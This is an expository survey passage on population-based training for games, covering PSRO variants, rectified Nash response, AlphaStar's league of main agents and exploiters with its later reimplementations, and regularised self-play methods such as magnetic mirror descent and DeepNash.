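Here (Ay)ₖ is the policy's average payoff against y, and xᵀAy is the average payoff of the whole mixture. A policy gains weight when it does better than average, just as a lizard colour becomes more common when its fitness is above the population's mean. The projection then raises any weight that has fallen below γ divided by the number of policies. With ten policies and γ = 0.4, each policy keeps at least 4 per cent of the weight.

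In Leduc poker, γ = 0.4 gave the least exploitable mixtures, while γ = 0.1 was best for winning against fixed opponents. PSRO improved faster at first than Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious play, but ended up more exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest it ended up more exploitable because PSRO draws a whole policy at the start of a game, whereas Heinrich and Silver's network learns an accurate average for each decision, including those late in a hand. However, PSRO won more against fixed opponents, probably because its policies had trained to exploit a range of flawed play.

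The best mixture for training is not necessarily the best one for play, because a training mixture should expose what the pool cannot yet do, while a playing mixture should be hard to exploit. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that standard PSRO typically uses the same fixed solver to compute both.

### Training on strengths

In some games, PSRO with a Nash mixture stops training too early. In the disc game, agents are points and the centre is the equilibrium. Any three points that form a rock-paper-scissors cycle around the centre can be mixed to play exactly like the centre. No response beats the centre, so PSRO adds no more agents, even if the three points are so close to the centre that they barely beat each other.

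Balduzzi and colleagues wanted the pool to keep growing in such cases. They define the effective diversity of a pool as

d = Σᵢⱼ pᵢpⱼ max(φ(wᵢ, wⱼ), 0),

where pᵢ is the weight of policy wᵢ in the table's equilibrium and φ is the payoff. This is the average size of the wins when two policies drawn from the equilibrium play each other, counting losses and draws as zero. It is zero if one policy beats all the others, since the equilibrium then contains only that policy. Policies that lose in novel ways add nothing, because they have no weight.

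For three evenly spaced points at distance 1 from the centre of the disc, each win is worth 0.87 and the effective diversity is 0.29. At distance 0.5, the effective diversity is only 0.07. The two pools would draw with each other if both played their equilibrium mixtures, but the pool at distance 1 would win far more from an opponent that always plays rock.

Rectified Nash response is a method for raising effective diversity. It trains a new version of each policy that has positive weight in the equilibrium. The new version trains only against the equilibrium policies that the original beats or ties with, in proportion to their weights. The pool keeps the originals and adds the new versions.

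The geometry of the disc explains why it helps a policy to practise against opponents it already beats. Put rock at 0 degrees, scissors at 120 and paper at 240, so that each beats the next one anticlockwise. The gradient for a learner is its opponent's position turned 90 degrees clockwise. Rock's gradient points to 30 degrees against scissors, which is mostly outwards, and to 150 degrees against paper, which is mostly inwards and towards scissors. With a step size of 0.1, one round of training on strengths moves all three points 8.8 per cent further from the centre and increases the area of their triangle by 18 per cent. One round on weaknesses moves them 8.5 per cent closer and reduces the area by 16 per cent.

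A policy that works on its weaknesses becomes more like the others in the pool, so the pool as a whole covers fewer strategies. Leaving weaknesses unfixed would still be poor advice for a single player that has to face every opponent alone, because it has no teammates to cover for it.

The method can also reward variety that is little use against new opponents. Suppose each policy has a quirk that can be exploited by a trick that works against no other policy. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that rectified Nash response would then find these tricks one after another and fill the pool with narrow specialists. Each specialist counts as diverse because it beats some policy.

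Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, point out that rectified Nash response considers differences in the results policies get against various opponents, but not differences in what the policies do. They rewarded new policies for both kinds of difference. Their pools were the least exploitable of those they compared in two simple types of game, and had the best goal difference in a football simulator.

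### Blotto and Lotto

Balduzzi and colleagues tested rectified Nash response on Colonel Blotto and Differentiable Lotto, the two cyclic resource-allocation games in which plain self-play had done worst. They gave each method the same number of calls to the best-response trainer, which used reinforcement learning in Blotto and gradient ascent in Lotto. The experiments covered 1,000 games of Blotto and 500 of Lotto with nine customers placed at random in a square.

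Two methods were compared by having each final pool play its best mixture against the other pool and recording the average payoff. A pool gains nothing from having many members that beat weak opponents, because the other side can leave its weak members out. Rectified Nash response outperformed self-play, the equal mixture and the Nash mixture in both games, across a wide range of training budgets.

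All the methods increased the area that their Lotto pools covered in a two-dimensional plot, but only rectified Nash response did so at every iteration. This is weaker evidence than the head-to-head results, because the method optimises something close to that area. The budget also left out the computation needed to fill the payoff tables, which grows with the square of the pool's size. Because both games are highly cyclic, the results don't show whether the method is worth the computation in a game where skill matters more than style.

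Even in these games, keeping old agents may matter as much as the choice of mixture. In Blotto, but not in Lotto, self-play slightly beat the equal and Nash mixtures when all its agents were kept, even though it trained each one only against the latest version and used no payoff table.

### Cost and missing information

Researchers in 2026 disagree about which part of PSRO is most expensive. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Free PSRO*, blame the payoff table. If each of N players has M policies, completing the table after the latest additions takes

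(Mᴺ − (M − 1)ᴺ) × K

games, where K is the number of games played per entry. With four players, ten policies each and 1,000 games per entry, this comes to about 3.4 million games, compared with roughly 10,000 to train one best response. With two players it is only 19,000, so the table is a much smaller burden in the games where researchers most often use PSRO.

Liu and colleagues do without these extra games. They record how the new policy does against each opponent during training and use those results as a rough version of the table. They also cap the pool, at about 30 policies in their experiments, and delete one whenever a new one would exceed the limit. To choose which one to delete, they sort the policies into layers by repeatedly solving the table and setting aside the policies in the equilibrium, as in the spinning-top study. They then remove the policy with the least weight in the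 bottom layer. Deleting the policy with the lowest average result could be a mistake, because it might be the only one that beats a dominant rival.

Their version was less exploitable than standard PSRO in Leduc poker and in two-player Goofspiel, a bidding game played with cards. Standard PSRO took 2.58 times as long in Leduc poker, 1.81 times as long in two-player Goofspiel and 6.23 times as long with three players. Deleting policies at random made the results much worse.

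In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) try to train best responses with fewer games. Standard PSRO trains each player's response in separate games, whereas they record one set of games in which all players follow their current mixtures, and train every player's response on those recordings. The simplest version got stuck in Leduc poker because the recordings contained too few of the unfamiliar situations that a better response would lead to. To fix this, they had players try out the responses they were learning, and this version came close to PSRO's accuracy with half as many training games.

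They also proved that if players depart from the current mixture with probability δ and find responses within ε of the best, the method ends within ε + 2Rδ of an equilibrium, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. The best experimental results came at δ = 0.5, where the bound is ε + R. Every set of strategies satisfies that bound, since no player can gain more than R by switching, so only the experiments support this setting.

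Both of these methods reduce the computation needed for each iteration. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the number of iterations. They prove that for any solver that uses only the payoff table, there is a game on which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. A game with 100 strategies can require 99 additions. Some of these games have an equilibrium that consists of a single strategy, and a solver with access to all the payoffs in the full game could reach it in at most three additions.

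The table leaves out strategies that aren't yet in the pool, so the solver's equilibrium can lose to them. In rock-paper-scissors, if the pool contains only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, which loses 1 per game to scissors. Playing rock one-third of the time and paper two-thirds would lose at most 1/3 per game on average to any opponent. A pool's population exploitability is the lowest worst-case loss that any mixture of its strategies can achieve, which here is 1/3.

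Zhang and colleagues' Global PSRO uses population exploitability to decide which responses to add. It trains responses to several different mixtures, estimates how much adding each would lower the population exploitability, and keeps the one that lowers it most. It also adds a response trained against the enlarged pool's least exploitable mixture. In Goofspiel with 13 cards, its estimated population exploitability was 0.046 after about 154 million steps of play. With the same budget, standard PSRO with a Nash mixture reached 0.193, and the best of the other methods reached 0.132. In Kuhn poker, a tiny three-card game, the standard method was slightly better, presumably because its table soon resembles the full game. Picking among the candidates at random removed much of Global PSRO's advantage, so the gain came largely from how it chooses responses, not just from having more candidates.

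### Policies written as code

In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), Hennes, Li and colleagues replaced the training of a neural network with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that wrote each new policy as a program. The model received the rules of the game and either the source code of the opponents in the current mixture or a description of how they play. In one version it wrote a single program, and in another it could revise a losing program up to ten times. A third version used AlphaEvolve, a system that repeatedly has a language model modify programs, favouring high-scoring ones as starting points for further changes.

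The resulting strategies played 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs, most of which have patterns that an opponent can exploit. The revising version won by 160 points on average, and its worst result was a loss by 38. PSRO with a neural network lost by 109 on average and by 423 at worst, whereas random play would break even on average. AlphaEvolve won by 51 on average and lost by 25 at worst, but its worst result varied so much between runs that its advantage over the revising version on that measure is uncertain. When the language model received no information about its opponents, the worst loss grew to 614.

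In 100-hand matches of Leduc poker, the AlphaEvolve version lost by only 4.4 to a near-equilibrium player. Against the three test opponents, it earned more on average than that player did, because it learned during a match how often its opponent folded and adjusted its bets. Three opponents are a narrow test, though, and one of them always calls while another always folds.

The programs are readable, which is unusual for the products of self-play. The strongest rock-paper-scissors program runs 32 predictors of the opponent's next move and relies on those that have recently done well. It would have finished between second and third in the competition that supplied many of the test programs. Hennes and colleagues acknowledge that the language model's training data probably described such strategies. PSRO therefore did not have to discover them from scratch, as it would with an untrained neural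 network.

Similar loops now also produce environments and problem-solving programs. *COvolve* (2026) uses PSRO to develop policies against environments, with language models writing both. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) applies the loop to programs that serve as heuristics, or rules of thumb for solving problems.

### Reweighting without reproduction

Standard PSRO changes how often a learner meets each policy, but it never copies or deletes a policy. In the rock-paper-scissors example, rock's weight falls from 1 to 0 and then rises to a third, whereas a lizard colour that had gone extinct could not recover. Even when the solver uses the replicator equation, it only changes probabilities. If a policy's weight doubles, the learner meets it twice as often, but no new policy descends from it.

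The learner's objective depends on which policies are in the pool and in what proportions, but it changes only in steps because the mixture stays frozen while each new policy trains.

Some variants come closer to natural selection. In rectified Nash response, only policies in the equilibrium leave descendants, one modified copy each, which is a simple form of differential reproduction. But a policy with 60 per cent of the equilibrium weight leaves no more descendants than one with 1 per cent, and parents are never removed. The simulation-free version removes weak policies but does not copy strong ones, so it resembles the culling that Godfrey-Smith considers insufficient on its own. Global PSRO discards most of its candidates, but judges them by how much they improve the pool rather than how much they win.

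AlphaEvolve copies and modifies successful programs inside the best-response step. The programs compete for the highest score against a frozen mixture, so how common one program is doesn't affect another's score. Success depends on the other policies only in the outer loop, which doesn't reproduce anything.

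## AlphaStar's league

PSRO calculates a learner's opponents from a payoff table. AlphaStar, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II, also keeps a table of results, but its engineers gave each learner a fixed role with its own rule for picking opponents. Twelve networks trained side by side for 44 days, and their saved copies brought the league to almost 900 players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reported that the final versions rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players on Battle.net, the game's official online matchmaking service.

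In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies, and a player who loses every building loses the game. Each player commands one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. Players see only what is near their own units, so they have to scout to learn what the opponent is doing. A game lasts about ten minutes and takes thousands of actions, each chosen from roughly 10²⁶ possibilities. Strategies counter each other. An early attack can beat a player who is still investing in the economy but fail against one who has prepared for it.

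### Starting from human games

Trial and error is a poor way to discover new strategies in StarCraft II. Suppose a network has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries air units, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training will push it back to ground units. To win with air units, it would have to find, by chance, a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps.

Vinyals and colleagues first trained one network for each race to imitate human players by predicting their actions in 971,000 recorded games, all from the top 22 per cent of players. They then refined the networks on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. The resulting supervised agents rated above 84 per cent of human players before any reinforcement learning.

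All twelve learners in the league started from these supervised agents. Training penalized each learner when its choices drifted from the supervised agent's. Main agents, the ones meant for use after training, sometimes earned extra reward for following the build order of a randomly chosen human game. Apart from this bonus, the reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

### Main agents and exploiters

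The league had three kinds of learner, divided equally among the three races. Each learner periodically saved a frozen copy of itself, which joined the league as a permanent opponent.

| | Main agents (3) | Main exploiters (3) | League exploiters (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To beat everyone | To beat the current main agents | To find strategies that nobody in the league can beat |
| Opponents | 35% current main agents, 50% all saved players, 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or their older versions if the current ones are too strong | All saved players |
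| Saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| After saving | Continues training, never resets | Always resets to the supervised agent | Resets to the supervised agent with 25% probability |

Each learner processed about 50,000 steps a second, so 2 billion steps took around 11 hours.

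A main agent's games against current main agents are ordinary self-play, except that the opponent may play a different race. "Forgotten" opponents are old versions of the main agents that the agent used to beat but no longer can. If it has forgotten none and no past exploiter is hard for it to beat, the 15 per cent of games reserved for these two groups also goes to self-play.

A main exploiter begins each run with the supervised agent's skills and faces opponents that may have trained for weeks. As long as it wins less than 20 per cent of its games against a current main agent, it plays half its games against older versions, which are easier to beat. It needs only one strategy that the main agents can't handle, not general skill at StarCraft. If it finds one, the main agents have to learn a defence against its frozen copy. The exploiter is then reset and looks for a different strategy.

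League exploiters look for weaknesses shared by the whole league. No main exploiters train against them, so they can specialise in strategies that would be easy to counter.

### Prioritised fictitious self-play

To avoid the games that fictitious play wastes on easy opponents, AlphaStar uses prioritised fictitious self-play, which picks opponents according to the learner's win rates against them. If the learner beats saved player B with probability x_B, it meets B with probability

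P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ_C f(x_C),

where the sum runs over all the saved players it could meet and f is a weighting function. The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours opponents that often beat the learner. With p = 0 this is ordinary fictitious play, and as p grows, the hardest opponent takes a larger and larger share of the games. The alternative is f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the learner's own strength. Main exploiters use it, and so do main agents that are struggling.

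Here is how often a learner would meet three opponents under each rule.

| Learner's win rate | Equal weights | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

In the third column, for instance, the weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. They add up to 0.90, and 0.64/0.90 is 71 per cent.

The rule matters most when a dangerous opponent is rare. Suppose a main agent wins 90 per cent of its games against each of 99 saved players but only 20 per cent against one exploiter. With equal weights, it meets the exploiter in 1 game out of 100. Raising its win rate against the exploiter to 90 per cent would lift its average only from 89.3 to 90 per cent, so training barely rewards the improvement. With weights of (1 − x)², the exploiter has a weight of 0.64 and the other 99 players have a combined weight of 0.99, so the exploiter takes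 39 per cent of the games. Its share falls to 20 per cent once the main agent wins half of these games, and to 1 per cent once it wins 90 per cent.

Vinyals and colleagues describe the rule as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst result instead of the average one. It lacks fictitious play's guarantee because Robinson's theorem applies to averages in which every past choice counts equally. For example, suppose a rock-paper-scissors league holds one player for each move, a draw counts as half a win, and the weight is (1 − x)². A learner that always throws rock meets paper in 80 per cent of its games and rock in the rest, so its best response is scissors. If it switches completely, it meets mostly rock, and its best response becomes paper. A learner that throws each move a third of the time would meet all three players equally often and have no reason to change, but the rule alone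 doesn't ensure that the learner reaches that mix.

Unlike PSRO, this rule needs only the learner's own results, which are cheap to update as the learner improves.

### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested the system's components in a simplified setting, with Protoss against Protoss on one map. Training lasted 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of what a main agent received in the full league. Unless a test required otherwise, they trained only main agents, with half self-play and half prioritised play. They rated the resulting agents against a fixed set of opponents: 17 agents trained to follow particular strategies, and the first 20 main agents and first 20 league exploiters from a full Protoss league.

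Main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Exploitability improved more. Vinyals and colleagues measured it by relative population performance, the expected win rate when two leagues play each other and each uses its equilibrium mixture. This win rate rose from 6 per cent with main agents only to 35 per cent with main exploiters and 62 per cent with both. However, each of the twelve learners in the full league had the same hardware, so three-quarters of the computation went to exploiters, which nobody intended to use after training.

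The AlphaStar researchers also compared ways of choosing opponents when there were no exploiters. To measure forgetting, they took each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over training.

| Opponents | Test Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | About 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Prioritised only | 1,273 | About 70% |
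| All past versions equally | 1,143 | About 70% |

Plain self-play reached an Elo rating almost as high as the mixed scheme's. But at a typical point in training, a self-play agent lost more often than not to at least one of its own earlier versions, which a rating averaged over many opponents does not show. Playing only past versions prevented this forgetting but made learning much slower. The mixed scheme kept most of the advantages of both.

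Human data made a bigger difference than either exploiters or matchmaking. Without any human data, the agent's rating was 149. The supervised agent was rated 936 before any reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning starting from that agent raised the rating to 1,020. Adding a penalty for departing from human play raised it to 1,400, and adding rewards for following human build orders raised it to 1,540. The strategies in the league were therefore largely variations on what people already played, so the league's success is weak evidence that competition alone would have found them.

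### Did the league go in circles?

Vinyals and colleagues computed the equilibrium mixture of the whole league at successive points in training and found most of the weight on recent players. One player created on day 20 entered the mixture immediately and dropped out five days later, when it was dominated by newer players. If the league had been cycling, old players would have kept returning to the mixture.

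The league contained many rock-paper-scissors loops, but nearly all of them involved exploiters. Counting one agent as beating another only if it won at least 70 per cent of their games, Vinyals and colleagues found around 3,000,000 loops with at least one exploiter and around 200 among main agents alone. Part of the difference arose because there were more exploiters. If each main agent saved about 95 copies, as its schedule implies, there were some 3.8 million possible trios of main agents and 117 million trios with an exploiter. Loops then made up about 2.6 per cent of the trios with an exploiter and 0.005 per cent of the main-agent trios, a ratio of roughly 500. The main agents thus improved more or less in a line, while the exploiters countered one another in loops.

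Main agents also did better over time against the 17 strategy-following agents, which they never met in training. This is the most useful of these results because the others compare the league only with itself, and an equilibrium over saved players gives no weight to strategies the league never found.

The main exploiters became less successful as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as a sign that the main agents were becoming harder to exploit. But a main exploiter restarts from the supervised agent and trains for at most 4 billion steps, while the main agents it faces never stop training. The decline could also mean that later exploiters didn't have enough time to find the weaknesses that remained.

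### Play against people

For the Battle.net tests, AlphaStar had to move a camera around the map as a person does, and could take at most 22 distinct actions every five seconds. Each of the three final agents played 30 games under anonymous accounts. Their ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, which placed all three in Grandmaster, the top league.

Vinyals and colleagues kept AlphaStar anonymous to measure its strength against ordinary opponents. An opponent who found a weakness in one game had no way to arrange a second, so the test did not directly measure how vulnerable AlphaStar was to people who play it repeatedly and study its habits, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

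Even these games showed signs of such weaknesses. Four years later, Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, examined the published recordings and found that Grandmaster players had easily beaten AlphaStar with some uncommon strategies. One was the cannon rush, in which a player builds defensive turrets next to the opponent's base early in the game. Huang and colleagues blame poor scouting, since AlphaStar rarely checked what its opponent was planning. AlphaStar's developers knew of the cannon rush and gave it as an example of the strategies their 17 test agents followed.

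The Zerg agent also had a narrow repertoire. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) counted the units in the same recordings and found that the agent built only four kinds in games against other Zerg players. A league can contain many strategies even if no single member can play them all.

Huang and colleagues later tested their own system, ROA-Star, by having three professional players each play it 20 times, with recordings available to watch between games. ROA-Star led all three at first, but its win rate dropped as they learned its habits and tried more strategies. It finished at 12–8 against one and 10–10 against the other two. Its early results alone would have overstated its strength against a determined opponent. The same may be true of AlphaStar's results from 30 games per race, which did not include such a test.

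### Did winners replace losers?

The final AlphaStar system added frozen copies of its learners to the league, but no learner restarted from one of these copies. Unlike population-based training, the system did not copy winners' weights over losers'. An exploiter always reset to the same supervised agent, whether it had beaten all three main agents or had run out of time without beating any. DI-engine, an open-source reimplementation of the league, calls its reset function "mutate", but for a main exploiter the function only reloads the supervised agent.

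An exploiter that reached a 70 per cent win rate early saved its copy early and could start looking for another weakness. A run of quick successes therefore put more players into the league, though none of them had descendants. The league kept weak players but matched them with learners less and less often.

An earlier version of AlphaStar was closer to an evolving population. According to DeepMind's January 2019 blog post *AlphaStar*, new competitors branched from existing ones and inherited weights already trained in the league. Competitors could also have different objectives, such as beating a single rival, or beating many rivals while building more of a particular unit, and these objectives changed during training. The post does not mention any rule that made winners branch more often or replace losers.

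That league ran for 14 days, and its agents played only Protoss. Early on they favoured risky rushes, including photon cannon rushes, but later they abandoned them. DeepMind drew the agents for its exhibition matches from the league's equilibrium mixture. They beat the professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each, under looser limits on speed and vision than in the later Battle.net tests. In a further game, MaNa beat a prototype that had to use the camera.

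### Exploiters that cannot keep up

Few organisations could afford the hardware to repeat the experiment. Han and colleagues, at the Chinese company Tencent, estimated that AlphaStar used 3,072 specialised processor cores and ran 192,000 games at once. They rebuilt the league for Zerg-against-Zerg games using 144 graphics processors, and generated training data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the rest of the league also showed little variety.

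Han and colleagues trace the problem to the resets. At their training speed, giving exploiters as many steps as AlphaStar's had would have taken more than ten days per run. With shorter runs, exploiters that reset to the supervised agent could hardly catch up with the main agent, and they fell further behind as training continued. Han and colleagues think AlphaStar had a milder form of the problem. Its league exploiters kept improving despite their resets, but its main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agents late in training, which made them a questionable use of computation.

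Han and colleagues' solution was an "evolutionary exploiter", which restarts from whichever of its predecessors does best against the current main agent, a form of differential reproduction. In short runs, however, this filled the league with strong exploiters that all played much the same way. The researchers therefore used a gentler rule in their main experiment, restarting each exploiter from a predecessor that won between 20 and 50 per cent of its games against the main agent and had no successor yet. If several qualified, they used the one closest to 50 per cent, and if none did, the exploiter restarted from a supervised agent. Some of these supervised agents had extra training on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, to give the exploiters different starting points.

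With this rule, the exploiters stayed competitive throughout 57 days of training. The final main agents won 35 of 36 games against four expert players, two of whom ranked at Grandmaster level. Inheritance was one of several changes. Han and colleagues also wrote rules to teach the main agent some of the game's logic, and late in training they added a penalty for straying from the version saved about 12 hours earlier. The league became markedly stronger after that.

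Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, found the same weakness when they rebuilt AlphaStar's league for Protoss. They argue that free exploration becomes hopeless once the main agent is strong, so they gave most exploiters build orders to practise. Half of the exploiter runs started from the supervised agent and practised build orders that the main agent carried out badly, to find strategies it had not learned well. Another 30 per cent started from the main agent's latest weights and practised a build order that the main agent already won with, to find flaws in how it handled its units. The remaining 20 per cent explored freely, as in AlphaStar.

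They then compared ROA-Star with their rebuilt AlphaStar after ten days of training on the same hardware. Against all the players in both leagues, ROA-Star's main agent won an average of 84 per cent of its games, and the rebuilt AlphaStar's won 70 per cent. Their lowest win rates against any single player were 44 per cent and 1 per cent. Some of the improvement came from another addition, a component that predicts the opponent's strategy and rewards scouting. In five-day runs, the new exploiters alone raised the lowest win rate from 6 to 21 per cent, and the full system reached 50 per cent.

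The comparison is less informative about the original AlphaStar, because the rebuilt exploiters got at most a tenth as many steps per run as DeepMind's. Over the full ten days, the rebuilt main agent got only about 5 per cent of the original's experience. Exploiters fell behind in both leagues, but probably much sooner in the rebuilt one.

Exploiters also learn slowly because they get their reward only at the end of a game. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, give them a signal after every action by using the main agent's own estimate of its prospects. In a zero-sum game, whatever is bad for the main agent is good for the exploiter. If R is the ordinary reward for an action and Q is the main agent's estimate of how well it will do from the next state with its best action, the exploiter's reward is

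R − αγ max Q,

where γ is a discount slightly below 1 and α sets how much the estimate counts. The extra term is absent on the last step. The main agent learned its estimate against other opponents, so it may be wrong about this one, and Bairamian and colleagues keep α small, at 0.01 in their largest test.

That test used *For Honor*, a commercial sword-fighting game, with a league that had no league exploiters. In 100 hours, 16 of the new exploiters reached an 85 per cent win rate against the then-current main agent, compared with 13 ordinary ones. The gap is small, but in a separate 24-hour comparison, the best main agent trained with the new exploiters won 80 per cent of 1,000 duels against the best one trained with ordinary exploiters. Much of the benefit may come from any kind of frequent reward. When exploiters instead earned a reward for every hit they landed, the resulting main agent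 won 76 per cent of duels against the ordinary one, but only 34 per cent against the one trained with the new method.

In a recent league for the card game Exploding Kittens, the learner ran short of good opponents for a different reason. *ALPHA-KITTEN* (Ananda Kumar, 2026) used prioritised play with the weight x(1 − x), which should favour even matches, but its league had no exploiters, only saved copies of the learner and some fixed outside players, such as a rule-based program. By the end of training, the learners in one set of runs were winning between 66 and 82 per cent of their games. Part of this came from always moving first, an advantage in this game. The rest shows a limit of any sampling rule, which can only choose among the opponents in the league.

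Ananda Kumar also varied how often the learner met the outside players. In one version, outsiders had to make up at least 40 per cent of the learner's opponents on average. This version did best against all four outside test opponents. Two language models won 7.3 per cent of their games against it, and 14.8 per cent against an otherwise identical version without the quota. But in a playoff among 20 trained agents, its three entrants came 16th, 17th and 20th. Each version had only one random seed, so the exact ranks may not replicate.

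The card-game agents also beat one another in circles. Among the top 20, 15 per cent of trios formed a loop, compared with the 25 per cent expected if a coin toss decided which agent was stronger in each pair. The 15 per cent figure is not comparable with AlphaStar's, because here any win rate above half counted as a win. One agent lost to 11 of its 19 opponents but still came second in the playoff by games won, because it beat the weaker agents by wide margins.

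## Self-play by a single regularised learner

Leagues and policy pools exist partly because a learner that plays only its latest version can cycle through the same strategies. Regularising the learner can address this with fewer resources and no stored opponents. If training rewards the learner for staying somewhat random and limits how far its policy moves in one update, self-play can settle close to an equilibrium. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) describes regularisation towards a reference policy as the remedy for cycling that has worked.

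These learners use policy gradients. They play games with the current policy, then raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular version, removes the incentive to change an action's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion in one update. Engineers often add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability over many actions.

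### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, studied an update rule that makes both restraints explicit. Magnetic mirror descent chooses the next policy π to maximise

E[q_t(A)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t).

The first term is the average payoff of an action A drawn from π when play otherwise follows the current policy π_t. KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)) measures how far π is from a reference policy ρ, the "magnet", and α sets how strongly π is pulled towards it. The last term penalises distance from the current policy, so a small η means small steps. If ρ is uniform, the middle term is an entropy bonus plus a constant.

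With a finite list of actions, the maximum has a closed form:

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ [π_t(a) ρ(a)^(αη) e^(η q_t(a))]^(1/(1+αη)).

Take ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a uniform magnet, η = 0.5 and a learner that starts with the half-rock mixture and plays only itself.

| Updates | Rock, paper, scissors (%) with α = 0 | Exploitability | Rock, paper, scissors (%) with α = 0.5 | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
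| 0 | 50, 25, 25 | 0.25 | 50, 25, 25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 22, 55, 23 | 0.34 | 31, 37, 32 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 20, 18, 62 | 0.43 | 33, 33, 34 | 0.01 |
| 24 | 68, 15, 17 | 0.51 | 34, 33, 33 | 0.003 |

Without the magnet, the learner cycles through favouring rock, paper and scissors, and drifts away from the equilibrium at any step size. The payoffs push it sideways around the equilibrium, as in the disc game. Near the equilibrium, each sideways step multiplies the learner's distance from it by about 1 + η²/6, while the magnet divides that distance by 1 + αη. Halving the step size quarters the outward drift but only halves the inward pull, so for any positive α, the pull exceeds the drift if the steps are small enough.

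Sokota and colleagues proved a general version for two-player zero-sum games with one decision per player. If η is at most α/L², where L is the largest payoff in the game, the distance to a regularised equilibrium shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + αη with every update. The current policy converges, whereas in fictitious play only the average policy does.

A regularised equilibrium usually differs from a Nash equilibrium. The two coincide in the table only because the magnet there is the Nash strategy. If rock's win over scissors counts double, the Nash strategy is 25 per cent rock, 50 per cent paper and 25 per cent scissors, but a learner with α = 0.5 settles at 34, 44 and 22 per cent. An opponent who always throws paper then earns 0.12 per round. With α = 0.1, the learner settles at 27, 50 and 23 per cent and loses only 0.03 per round to that opponent, but the theorem's limit on η falls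 from 0.125 to 0.025. It therefore makes sense to start with strong regularisation and large steps and reduce both during training. Another option is to have the magnet follow the policy with a lag.

In small games, both options did about as well as or better than counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving poker-like games. That method tracks how much better each alternative would have done at every decision, and shifts probability towards the alternatives that would have improved the result.

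### Guarantees for games with many decisions

Convergence is harder to prove for games like poker, where a player makes a sequence of decisions with hidden information. Magnetic mirror descent is guaranteed to converge in these games if players update whole-game strategies using a special measure of distance, but not if they update each decision separately, as neural networks do. The separate updates still converged in Sokota and colleagues' experiments.

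Much of the difficulty is in valuing actions. Methods with guarantees usually multiply an action's expected payoff by the probability that the opponent and chance would bring the game to the point where the action is taken. Estimates of this product from sampled games can vary wildly. One way to avoid this problem requires each update to visit roughly as many positions as the square root of the game's size. For Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, that would be more than 10²⁰⁰ decision points, while playing one full game visits at most 4,000.

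*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method can converge in self-play on imperfect-information games. The method learns from complete sampled games and forces some exploration at every decision. It changes the policy more slowly at early decisions than at late ones, so that the late ones are learned under stable conditions.

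The guarantee is for the best iterate, so at least one policy produced during training comes very close to a regularised equilibrium, but that policy may not be the last. The proof relies on special features that PPO lacks, so it does not cover PPO. The evidence for the methods engineers use in practice comes from experiments.

### DeepNash

DeepMind's Stratego program, DeepNash, was an early large-scale experiment. Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that past opponents had helped stabilise self-play in StarCraft and other games, but said such tricks lack a theoretical foundation and are hard to tune.

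An alternative, regularised Nash dynamics, repeats three steps. First, it changes the rewards so that each player is penalised for departing from its own reference policy and rewarded when the opponent departs from theirs, which keeps the game zero-sum. The policies then follow the replicator equation until they converge. Finally, the converged policies become the new reference policies.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. If both references start at 99.9 per cent heads, the first round settles with the matching player at 90 per cent heads and the opponent at 26 per cent. With their settings, a second round would settle at about 47 and 39 per cent, and a third at about 48 and 50 per cent. The replicator equation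 normally describes competing types in a population, but here the types are the possible actions of one policy.

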